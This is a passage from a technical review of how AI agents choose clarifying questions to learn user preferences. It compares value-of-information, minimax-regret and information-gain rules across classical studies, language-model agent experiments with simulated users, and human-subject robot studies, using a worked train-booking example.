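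Solving the POMDP is difficult because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier trained an approximation in advance, which took about three hours for a problem with four outcomes. In results he called preliminary, the agent could then choose questions in hundredths of a second, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

It's unclear how often looking further ahead helps in practice. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, tested an agent that looks only one question ahead on a small grid where every square's reward is unknown to it. The agent chose two questions and gained 2.31 on average, compared with 1.60 for two random questions and 2.13 for the best fixed pair, chosen with hindsight. It could beat the fixed pair because it chose its second question after hearing the first answer. In a second, even smaller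 problem, the agent and the best fixed pair gained almost the same amount. Cohn couldn't compute the best adaptive plan for two questions, so the tests don't show how much the agent lost by not looking further ahead.

Later work replaced the explicit model of the user with learned predictions. In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues train neural networks on records of past sessions. Given the questions and answers so far, the networks predict how the user will answer the next question and how much the user will like the final recommendation. The agent can calculate the EVSI from these two predictions alone, without Bayes' rule or a prior over weights, and can also use them to search through possible series of questions.

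Martin and colleagues tested this on simulated users built from film ratings and music reviews. Each session had up to ten questions about whether the user liked a particular genre or tag. Recommendations based on the learned predictions took much less time than those from a conventional Bayesian model and were at least as good, even though the simulated users had linear utilities, as the Bayesian model assumed.

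Checking every question one step ahead generally led to better recommendations than selectively searching longer series of questions. Searching the longer series exhaustively was feasible only for the dataset with 18 genres. Selective search can still be useful when there are too many questions to check them all. The learned approach has no reward parameters, so it can show which question is valuable but not which of the user's weights makes it valuable.

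### Asking to reduce the worst case

An agent that uses minimax regret needs only a range for each weight. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compare three ways for it to choose a question. The most cautious method scores each question by how much its less helpful answer would reduce the maximum regret. In the booking, the question about *h* scores zero, because one of its two answers leaves the maximum regret at €45. If *h* were the only thing the agent could ask about, it would ask nothing, even though the other answer would reduce the maximum regret to €30.

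Another rule takes the plain average over the two answers. It can keep choosing a question that has an excellent but impossible answer. For example, if the agent already knows that an hour is worth at most €30, it learns nothing by asking whether it is worth more than €30. The third rule avoids this by weighting each answer by its probability. For the booking, it gives an expected improvement of €31.20 for *r* and €7.50 for *h*.

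Wang and Boutilier tested the rules on an agent that bids for three goods at auction, with 27 possible combinations of bids. They simulated 40 users, whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1. The cautious rule stopped after at most five questions, leaving an average maximum regret of 0.8. The plain-average rule reduced it to 0.18 after 40 questions. The probability-weighted rule brought it below 0.1 within 20 questions, and by then the agent nearly always made the best choice.

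They also simulated an agent that books flights from Toronto to San Francisco for travellers who care about delays, missed connections and losing their hotel room. Most of the travellers had similar preferences. With a prior that roughly described them, the agent found the best flight within four questions in every run. It also did well with a prior that treated all preferences as equally likely. The prior affects only which questions the agent asks, so a bad prior can waste questions but doesn't invalidate the limit on regret.

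A wrong answer does invalidate it, because each answer permanently rules out part of the range, and a mistake can rule out the user's true weight. If 3% of answers are wrong, there is a 46% chance of at least one mistake in 20 questions.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends the approach to agents that plan over many steps. The agent knows a range for the reward of each action in each state. To find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, the computer repeatedly searches for the rewards and rival policy that make the current policy look worst, then finds a new policy that does well against all the rivals found so far. Exact calculations were feasible only for small problems, but an approximation had an average error well below 10%.

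The agent then asks whether one reward is above the middle of its range, so either answer halves the range. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways to choose which reward to ask about. The simpler way is to choose the reward with the widest range. The other is to multiply the width of each range by how often the agent's policy or the rival policy would collect that reward, and choose the reward with the largest result.

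In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent that weighted the ranges found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, though it reduced the total width of the ranges by only about a third. The agent that always picked the widest range reduced the total width by 84%, but its regret fell more slowly. Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't have helped, because halving any range provides exactly one bit if every value in it is equally likely.

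In another test, an agent divided computing resources between two servers. It needed answers about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action to bring its regret close to zero. The reduction in questions is less dramatic than it sounds, because many combinations share the same underlying numbers: the value of resources to one server doesn't depend on the other. An agent that picked questions the same way, but chose the policy with the best guaranteed value, asked about 68% of the combinations.

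This may be partly because a guaranteed value can depend on rewards that don't affect the choice. Learning that the train trip is worth €600 would raise the guaranteed value of option Z from −€40 to €360, but the agent would book Z either way. Regret compares options under the same weights, so *T* cancels out.

The method of picking questions doesn't have this advantage. Multiplying a reward's range by how often a policy collects it gives the swing in that policy's value, which is the length of a bar on a tornado diagram. In effect, the agent draws one diagram for its own policy and one for the rival policy, then asks about the reward with the longest bar in either. In the booking, the strongest rival to Z is Y, and *T* has the longest bar in both diagrams. The agent would therefore ask about *T* first, which would be useless because *T* doesn't affect the difference between the two options.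 It could avoid this by using a diagram of that difference, in which *r* has a bar of €200, *h* one of €40 and *T* none. The problem probably mattered less in Regan and Boutilier's random tests, where each reward belonged to one action in one state and different policies would rarely collect it equally often.

Neither paper tests minimax regret against EVSI, so these results don't show which rule needs fewer questions.

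### Value of information against uncertainty

Cohn compares choosing questions by their value of information with choosing them by a rule based on entropy. In these tests, the agent asks what the user would do in a particular situation. Under the entropy rule, which Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, the agent asks about the situation in which it is most unsure what the user would do.

The first test was on a grid of 441 squares. Two unknown locations each attract or repel the agent, and there are 2,500 possible reward functions. Cohn varied the discount factor:

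| Discount factor | Better rule |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | value of information; the entropy rule was about as good as random questions |
| 0.9 | value of information for the first four questions |
| 0.99 | value of information for the first question, entropy after four or five |
| 0.999 | value of information |

With a low discount factor, only rewards near the starting square matter, so an agent using the value-of-information rule asks about that area. With a very high discount factor, the place where the agent finally settles matters most, so it asks about the best place to stay. An agent using the entropy rule asks the same kind of questions in both cases. The entropy rule can still do better over a series of questions, because the value-of-information rule optimizes each question individually rather than the whole series.

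The value of information also takes longer to calculate. In a second test, on motorway driving, evaluating one question took about 200 times as long as with the entropy rule. The agent couldn't check every possible question, but it could check many more with the entropy rule, so it did better with that rule when it had less than about three seconds. Cohn then used entropy to make a shortlist and picked the question on it with the highest value of information. This did at least as well as either rule alone, however much time was available.

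Such a shortlist works only if the preferences the agent is most uncertain about tend to be the ones that matter to its decision. Cohn gives the example of an agent that recommends homes in Boston and has no idea whether its user likes high altitudes. The entropy rule could lead it to ask about altitude, which hardly varies between homes in Boston.

Cohn also proves that if the agent can ask any one question with *k* possible answers, it can't do better than to ask the user to choose between *k* plans. This is because *k* answers can lead to at most *k* different plans, and a user who chooses directly between those plans will pick the best of them. In the booking, a traveller who chooses accurately between X, Y and Z gives the agent the full EVPI of €20.50, while an exact answer about *r* is worth €13.60.

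Often the agent can't ask this question, for example because the plans are too complicated for the user to compare. Cohn's method then looks for a question that would help predict which plan the user would have chosen. A property agent deciding between two neighbourhoods, only one of which has good schools, might ask whether the customer has children. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues proposed an agent based on a similar idea, which asks only questions that help distinguish between policies that could plausibly be the best.

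### Comparisons with noisy answers

Many newer agents ask the user to compare two options, and allow for mistakes with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

If the options are equally good, the user picks each half the time. The larger the difference in quality, the more likely the user is to pick the better one. The number β sets how reliable the answers are, from random when β is zero to almost perfect when β is very large.

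Suppose β is 0.1 per euro in the booking example. A traveller for whom Y is €15 better than X picks Y 82% of the time, while one for whom Z is €170 better than X practically always picks Z. This changes how much each question is worth:

| Question | Information gain | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| "X or Y?" (depends on *h*) | 0.46 bits | €5.18 |
| "X or Z?" (depends on *r*) | 0.29 bits | €12.29 |

The question about Z kept 90% of the value of an exact answer. When the agent assumed that one answer in ten was wrong regardless of the stakes, the question about changing trains kept only 70%. In the Bradley–Terry model, people make most of their mistakes when the options are nearly equal, so a mistake does little harm.

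Comparisons also correct the information-gain rule's worst error, because the answer to a comparison can't depend on *T* and hardly depends on any parameter that makes only a small difference between the options. But the rule still ranks the question about *h* above the one about *r*.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses this model to decide when a robot should ask a question as well as which question to ask. Before deployment, the robot learns how to act under many possible preferences, such as different lanes, speeds and following distances for a car. At each step while driving, it considers asking the user to compare two possible next actions, and asks only if the question's value of information exceeds a threshold. In simulation, a car using this method drove better and asked fewer questions than cars that asked at random times or whenever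 they were uncertain.

The robot saves time by averaging the value of each action over the possible preferences instead of working out a new policy for every belief. This average assumes that the robot will act perfectly for the true preference after that action, which is too optimistic if the user's preference will still be unknown at the next decision. Myers and colleagues argue that the error partly cancels out because the robot is likely to ask at that point.

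### Questions about what demonstrations leave unclear

Information gain is still used, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) shows how much it depends on the agent's starting belief. The paper considers a robot arm that has learned from a person's demonstrations. Someone showing it how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to other people. The robot may then wrongly conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and will have to use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

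Merker and colleagues first sort the features of the task into three groups, using a method from their earlier work and a language model. They then change the robot's belief about the weights in each group:

- **well taught:** keep the belief from the demonstrations
- **poorly taught:** discard it and treat all weights as equally plausible
- **irrelevant:** assume that the weight is close to zero

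The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so most of its questions are about them.

The tests used two simulated tasks with four relevant features each, one or two of which were poorly taught. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the robot's choices of path were 13.0% better than with standard information gain after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The new belief also worked better than keeping the old one and choosing questions about the poorly taught features. But when the robot put a well-taught feature in the wrong group, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse position.

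In another version, the robot told the simulated person which features to focus on. This helped at first, but when only one feature was poorly taught, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who thinks only about the distance to other people doesn't reveal how much of that distance they would give up to stay further from the laptop. The robot needs to know this trade-off to choose a path.

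With this method, as with any based on information gain, the robot can ask about weights that wouldn't change its choice. It also can't discover that the person cares about something missing from its list of features, such as noise.

### Users who answer as the agent expects

In most of these tests, the simulated user answers the way the agent's model assumes people do. The women's answers in the prenatal tests always match the utilities on file, and the users in Regan and Boutilier's tests never make a mistake. In Cohn's grid, the true reward function is always one of the 2,500 on the agent's list. Merker and colleagues' simulated person chooses according to the formula the robot uses to interpret the choices, and ignores every feature the robot doesn't mention.

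Tests with simulated travellers who follow the agent's model can't show what happens when that model is wrong. Suppose the booking agent uses the Bradley–Terry model and values the answer to "X or Y?" at €5.18. If real travellers pick the worse train 40% of the time, acting on their answers loses an average of 50 cents. The comparison between X and Z is much safer, because acting on it would still help on average unless almost half of the travellers who don't mind changing picked Z by mistake.

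A few of the tests included some mismatch. Wang and Boutilier gave their flight agent the wrong prior. Cohn's simulated drivers had learned their driving imperfectly, so their answers didn't always fit the reward function they were meant to follow, and Cohn had the agent allow for some inconsistency. These tests cover inaccurate priors and small errors, but not people whose preferences change during the conversation or who interpret a question differently from the designer.

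The designer also sets the penalty for asking a question. Boutilier used penalties between 0.01 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, a range that includes the point where the series of questions about the six outcomes stops being worthwhile. Myers and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold until the robot asks the desired number of questions. In both cases the penalty is the same for every question in the conversation.

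## Experiments with language-model agents and simulated users

The agents in those simulations started with a list of reward parameters, a prior and a formula for scoring outcomes, but an assistant told "Book me a flight to London" has none of these. Researchers now use language models to supply all three, and in several 2026 experiments the resulting agents estimated the value of each question before asking it.

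### How a language model fills in the calculation

The agent still computes the EVSI of a question minus the cost of asking, but the numbers come from prompts. It has the language model:

1. list several things the user might want
2. estimate how likely each one is, given the conversation so far
3. propose a few questions
4. predict how a user with each of those wishes would answer
5. revise the probabilities after each predicted answer
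6. score the best action under the old and the revised probabilities

Ordinary code does the rest of the arithmetic.

Two systems implement this plan differently. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues have the model state a probability for each possibility, and give the agent a fixed penalty for each question it asks. REVOIR, built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, starts with about five interpretations of a request. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the agent converts the scores into probabilities. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it equals the value of a perfect answer.

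The result can depend heavily on the probabilities in step 2. Suppose someone booking a train mentions a pushchair. The options are X, Y and Z from the earlier booking, and the model has to estimate the chance that changing trains would cost this traveller €200. If answers are 90% correct, the question about changing is worth:

| Model's estimate | Best choice without asking | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
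| 8% | X | €9.48 |
| 20% | Z | €18.20 |
| 60% | Z | €0.60 |

If each question costs €6, the agent should ask in the first two cases and book Z without asking in the third. All three estimates seem defensible for a traveller with a pushchair, so a poor estimate from the model could easily lead the agent to ask an unnecessary question or skip a useful one.

### Guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses

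Dong and colleagues tested their method with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on four tasks. In the first two, the agent asks yes/no questions to identify one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, or one of 15 illnesses, worth 10 points. In the other two, it chooses a flight or shops online for someone whose request leaves out details. The researchers compared their method with agents that ask a fixed number of questions, that ask until their stated confidence reaches a threshold, or that decide for themselves when to stop.

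Examples from medical diagnosis and the animal game show how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking questions. Agents lost 0.05 points for each question. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after asking a patient nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent still estimated that another question was worth 0.70 points, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis after 13. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, an alpaca, at only 55% confidence. The threshold agent needed 17 questions to reach the same answer.

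The main results combine the two guessing tasks into one score. The published figures match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the value-of-information agent using GPT-4.1 scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. But an agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the illness scored slightly more, 14.40. When the penalty is that small, there is little to gain from choosing when to stop. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the fixed-question agent fell to 6.00 and the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

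Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of those matches must be narrow losses, like the one to the alternative that used 20 fixed questions. Their largest margin, 1.36 points, comes from a series of tests with Gemini at different costs. The main results show a margin of only 0.26 points for the same model, task and cost.

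The method did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. At 0.20 points per question, the Gemini agent lost 0.96 points on average, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. An agent with accurate beliefs would not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the Gemini agent must have overestimated the value of its questions.

### Choosing a flight for someone with hidden preferences

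Of the four tasks, the flight task is the most closely related to reward parameters. The agent sees five earlier choices by a user, each between three flights, and must predict which of three new flights the user will prefer. Each flight has eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline, and a hidden reward function determines how much the user likes it. The agent can ask about the user's preferences before making its prediction.

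For each feature, the language model gives the probabilities that the user prefers a lower value, prefers a higher one or doesn't care. It doesn't estimate numerical weights. When it writes a question, it also sees the three new flights and is instructed to ask about one aspect of the user's preferences that would help to decide between them.

The results for GPT-4.1 were:

| Method | Reward | Questions | Net reward at 0.01 per question | Net reward at 0.05 per question |
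|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Two questions | 0.32 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Four questions | 0.36 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Value of information, set for a cost of 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Value of information, set for a cost of 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The value-of-information agent needed only one or two questions to get the same reward that another agent got from four. With Gemini, it earned 0.30 from 1.62 questions on average, compared with 0.25 from 1.53 for the best confidence threshold. This result is better evidence for the method than the results from the guessing games, because the agent had to learn about several preferences, only some of which could affect the choice.

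The last column of the table shows that when questions really cost 0.05, the agent did better if it was set for a cost of 0.01. The wrong cost shouldn't help if the agent estimates the value of questions accurately, so it seems to have undervalued them here, possibly because it values each question as if it were the last and so misses questions that are useful only in combination. With the same method, the agent therefore asked too many questions in one task and too few in another, which makes the problem hard to correct with a single adjustment.

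### Learning how someone likes breakfast

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household robot that prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The robot's score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the agents used the language model Llama-3.1-70B. For users the agents had not encountered before, the results were:

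| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Decides for itself when to ask | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets, with examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
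| Knows the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR beat the fine-tuned agent by 13 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared among its examples, but those examples included the users' own true preferences. The 56.0% figure is more relevant to an assistant meeting someone new.

Much of the improvement came from how REVOIR represents its beliefs. In the weakest version, each possibility the agent considers is a complete set of preferences, and the agent did no better than one that decided for itself when to ask. Giving each preference its own probability added more than 16 points. Using examples of other people's preferences as a rough prior added another 6 or 7. The number of questions hardly changed. The results don't include a version of REVOIR that asks no questions, so we can't tell how much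 of its success came from asking good questions and how much from guessing well.

The agent also stopped surprisingly early. Each question cost only 0.05 percentage points of preference satisfaction, and an agent that knew all the preferences satisfied nearly 10 points more than REVOIR did. Even a modest chance of learning something useful would have justified a third question. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it estimates the benefit by having the language model write a single plan, imagine the finished meal and score it. Either limitation could make a useful question look worthless. (The agent that always asked did worse despite its 22 questions, so a longer conversation doesn't guarantee a better breakfast.)

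### Value of information against information gain

To find out whether it matters that REVOIR calculates value, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant called REIGN. It works the same way, but chooses questions by information gain. They compared the two on ambiguous factual questions, where the user has one interpretation in mind and a language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the results at the lowest and highest word limits were:

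| Agent | Word limit | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions, if the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | low | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REIGN | low | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | high | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN | high | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |

Without any questions, the model scored 0.495. REIGN's scores were within a few hundredths of REVOIR's in every setting, and the test contained only 380 examples, so the scores alone don't separate the two rules, but the number of questions they asked does. At the high limit, REIGN asked about nine questions, and the extra ones didn't improve its answers.

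Factual questions are an easy test for information gain, since learning what the user means usually reveals which answer to give. In the train booking, the value of the trip was very uncertain but didn't affect the choice. The household task has more room for questions about such irrelevant uncertainties, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REIGN only on factual questions.

When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions, while REIGN asked about as many as before. The booking example shows why asking less makes sense. Suppose a traveller who dislikes changing trains can swap tickets at a cost of €10 in fees and trouble. If the agent books X without asking, 8% of travellers will swap, for an average cost of €0.80 per traveller, whereas asking everybody would cost €6 each. If the ticket can't be changed, asking becomes worthwhile again. At the low word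 limit, though, total interruptions rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24, because the corrections outnumbered the questions saved.

Other researchers use information gain to train a model to ask questions, so that it doesn't have to be calculated during the conversation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to help agents that handle customer requests for shops and airlines. During training, the model earns a reward if a question and its answer raise the probability it assigns to the customer's true goal, loses points if they lower it, and earns nothing for staying silent.

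The simulated customer in training was deliberately strict and revealed details only when the model asked specific questions. With a more helpful customer, the model could have earned rewards for asking vague questions.

Deng and colleagues report that the trained model raised the success rate of five different agents by an average of 3.7 percentage points, with about 1.2 questions per task. But their results for the individual agents show an average gain of 3.4 points, from 23.6% to 27.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline test, which has only 50 tasks, so each task changes the success rate on that test by 2 points.

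One of the agents completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague requests and 18.0% when it had the full requests from the start. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is the gain from perfect information, a rough equivalent of the EVPI. The trained model obtained 2.4 of those points. The success rate with full requests isn't a true upper limit, because allowing more questions in another test raised success above 21%. This agent apparently used information better when it arrived in pieces.

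A second training method, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), comes closer to measuring a question's value. It rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps a separate, fixed model predict the correct answer, so a reply that reveals a lot about the user but has no bearing on the answer earns nothing. The method also adds a bonus for asking when the request is labelled ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it is clear. On questions about financial tables, the larger trained model asked for clarification in 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. Before training, a version of the same model that decided for itself whether to ask did so more often in the clear cases.

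The 26% is less impressive than it looks, since only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, roughly 60% of the conversations in which the model asked for clarification didn't need any. The experiments don't compare either training method with a version trained on the value of information, so they show that information gain can teach a model to ask better questions, but not that it is the best measure to use.

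### Can the calculation rely on a model's probabilities?

The proof that free information can't hurt on average requires that an agent's current belief equal the average of the beliefs it might hold after an answer. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models violate this condition even in simple statistical tests.

The effect on a calculation can be large. In the booking example, the probability that the traveller minds changing trains should rise from 8% to 44% after a "yes" and fall to about 1% after a "no". Suppose the language model updates correctly after a "yes" but leaves the probability at 8% after a "no", because "no" was already the likely answer. The calculated value of the question is then −€2.30 instead of €9.48, so the agent does not ask it.

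*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models' probabilities mostly obey the basic rules of probability when collected in a single dialogue, but often contradict each other across separate conversations. An agent might therefore get better results by asking the model for its current belief and its belief after each possible answer in the same dialogue.

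Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues checked how often the possibility that the model rated most likely was the true one. The stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for illnesses. This check ignores the probabilities given to the other possibilities. Those also affect the value of asking a question, because the agent has to work out what it would do if its most likely guess were wrong.

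A language model may not need to do the arithmetic for reward weights itself. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies a flight task with four features, each with a hidden weight that takes one of five values. There are at most 625 combinations of weights, so a short program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Without special training, Gemma-2 9B matched the program's recommendations about as often as chance. It matched them 84% of the time after training on those recommendations, compared with 69% after training on the users' actual choices.

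The researchers also recovered estimates of the weights from the network's internal activity. The model trained on users' choices contained more information about the weights than its recommendations reflected, so an agent that relied only on those recommendations would lose some of that information. A safer design would use the language model to translate a user's words into evidence about the weights, and ordinary code to update beliefs about them and calculate the EVSI. None of these models asked questions, so the experiment tests only the belief part of the calculation.

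A simpler method is to ask the language model directly whether a piece of information is worth pursuing. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) tried this with 11 models, pairing 142 short arguments with 71 controversial topics and measuring the probability that each model would answer "Yes". The correlations between models were mostly between 0.20 and 0.60. In one disagreement, two Llama models gave an argument about multi-party systems a score near 1 for the topic of opposing collectivism, while all three Qwen models gave it a score near zero.

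The differences accumulate over a conversation. De Lima and Yang simulated interviews in which every model used the same rule to choose which of the possible views to ask about. After 100 choices, one model had covered 23 topics on average and another 45. The prompt's wording also mattered. One Qwen model gave views very similar to those the person had already confirmed a score of 0.26 when the instructions mentioned that repetition was less valuable, and 0.89 when they didn't.

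These interviews had no final decision, so there was no correct value for the models to agree on. They still suggest that an agent shouldn't substitute a model's opinion of a question for the calculation. It is unclear whether the calculation itself varies less between models, since it uses several other judgments by the same model.

### Simulated users and automatic judges

In the tests on factual questions, the language model GPT-4o-mini plays the user and also scores the answers. To check it, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recruited nine people from their university, who read finished conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them:

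| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| People satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| People not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user agreed with people in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. But people were satisfied in 74 cases, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed slightly more often. The simulated user was poor at recognising bad answers, accepting 7 of the 15 that people rejected, and it also rejected 10 that people would have accepted. A real user might therefore have interrupted the agent less often in the tests with corrections, but different mistakes might have gone uncorrected.

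The same volunteers made 96 comparisons between pairs of answers. They had no preference in 39 and agreed with the automatic scores in 41 of the other 57. That agreement is clearly better than chance, but scores that are wrong more than a quarter of the time can't establish which of two methods is better when the methods' scores differ by only one or two hundredths, unless the errors affect both methods equally.

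The scoring also didn't penalise long answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering immediately than any of the agents that asked questions, apparently because it covered several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it listed the actors from four or more versions. This can be a good strategy for a factual question, where reading a longer answer may be less trouble than replying to a question, but a booking agent can't do the same because the traveller needs only one ticket.

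In another test, the simulated user was inattentive, and one reply in five was a dismissal such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for these replies. With two Llama models, REVOIR still scored highest when its answer was final, and both REVOIR and REIGN continued to perform well even when the researchers made dismissals much more common. But a dismissal is a fairly harmless error because the agent can tell that it has learned nothing. The test didn't include confident answers that don't reflect what the user wants, which would do more damage.

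### Newer models and a missing ranking

None of these experiments used the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash date from 2025, and the Llama models in the household and factual tests are older. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested three more recent models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but all three are small, inexpensive versions.

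Newer models would probably give better probabilities and make fewer mistakes in updating them, so the published results may understate how well the calculation can work now. The calculation could also become less necessary if a strong model decides well by itself when to ask, but the evidence so far doesn't support this. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself, it asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Even a very capable model can't deduce a preference that the user has never revealed.

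These systems assign values to questions but seldom report which reward parameters matter most, although an agent like the one in the flight task already has most of what it needs to rank them. Suppose two flights are comparable except in price, number of stops and departure time. Flight A is cheaper, which adds 0.6 to its score if the user cares about price. Flight B has fewer stops, which adds 1 to its score if the user cares about stops. The model assigns a 90% probability that the user cares about price and a 50% probability that the user cares about stops. It has no information about whether the user prefers to leave early or late, but the departure times are only minutes apart, so we can treat their difference as zero.

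On average, A leads by 0.54 − 0.50, or 0.04. If the agent learned that the user cares about stops, it would switch to B and gain 0.46. If it learned that the user doesn't care about price, it would switch and gain 0.50. The ranking is:

| Preference | Information gain | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 bit | 0.23 |
| Price | 0.47 bits | 0.05 |
| Departure time | 1 bit | 0 |

The agent could produce this table without calling the language model again. The table would help researchers tell whether the agent asked a bad question because it had a wrong belief about the user or because it misjudged the value of the answer. A user could also correct the beliefs directly.

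## Studies with people answering the questions

In the booking example, the question about the cost of an hour was worth €5.50, assuming the traveller answered correctly nine times out of ten. The example also assumed that asking cost €6 and that the traveller had a settled preference to report.

Studies with people can only partly test these assumptions, because researchers don't know the participants' true weights and so can't mark their answers right or wrong. Researchers mostly ask participants how hard the questions were and whether they like what the agent does afterwards.

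### Questions that people cannot answer

Suppose a self-driving car knows only that its owner wants it to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split that range in half, it could ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which nobody could answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use this example to criticise a rule called volume removal. Under this rule, the agent prefers questions whose possible answers are all about equally likely:

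volume removal = 1 − sum over answers of P(answer)²

An answer can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can't tell the options apart. Volume removal treats both cases alike. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing an option with itself gets the highest possible score. (Their proof averages the squared probabilities when it should square the averages, but the theorem is true either way.)

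Information gain separates the two cases, because it is also equal to:

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | weights) ]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's weights, which is the person's own indecision. For two identical options, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. In the train booking, with the Bradley–Terry model of noisy answers used earlier, the scores are:

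| Question | Volume removal | Information gain | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X or X?" | 0.50 | 0 bits | €0 |
| "X or Y?" | 0.49 | 0.46 bits | €5.18 |
| "X or Z?" | 0.22 | 0.29 bits | €12.29 |

Of the three rules, only volume removal would lead an agent to ask the traveller to choose between X and X.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, a participant compared 30 pairs of movements, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order without knowing which rule had chosen them. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer information-gain pairs whose movements they couldn't tell apart, although the difference was significant only in the two simulated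 tasks.

At the end of those two tasks, participants saw a movement for each set of answers, planned with the weights learned from that set. On average they preferred the one based on information gain. This result is the most relevant to an agent because it concerns what the robot does with the answers, but it shows only that information gain beats a rule with a known flaw. The counts of wrong answers in the same paper come from simulated users.

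Participants had to choose one of the two movements even when they saw no difference, so some of their answers were probably guesses. In the simulations, adding an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers under both rules.

### Time and effort

In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people taught the robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it in two ways: by giving five demonstrations with a keyboard, and by giving one demonstration and then answering 15 comparison questions. The participants thought the robot did the task better after the questions, and preferred that method overall. With demonstrations alone, the robot often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block was closer than in training, it sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all.

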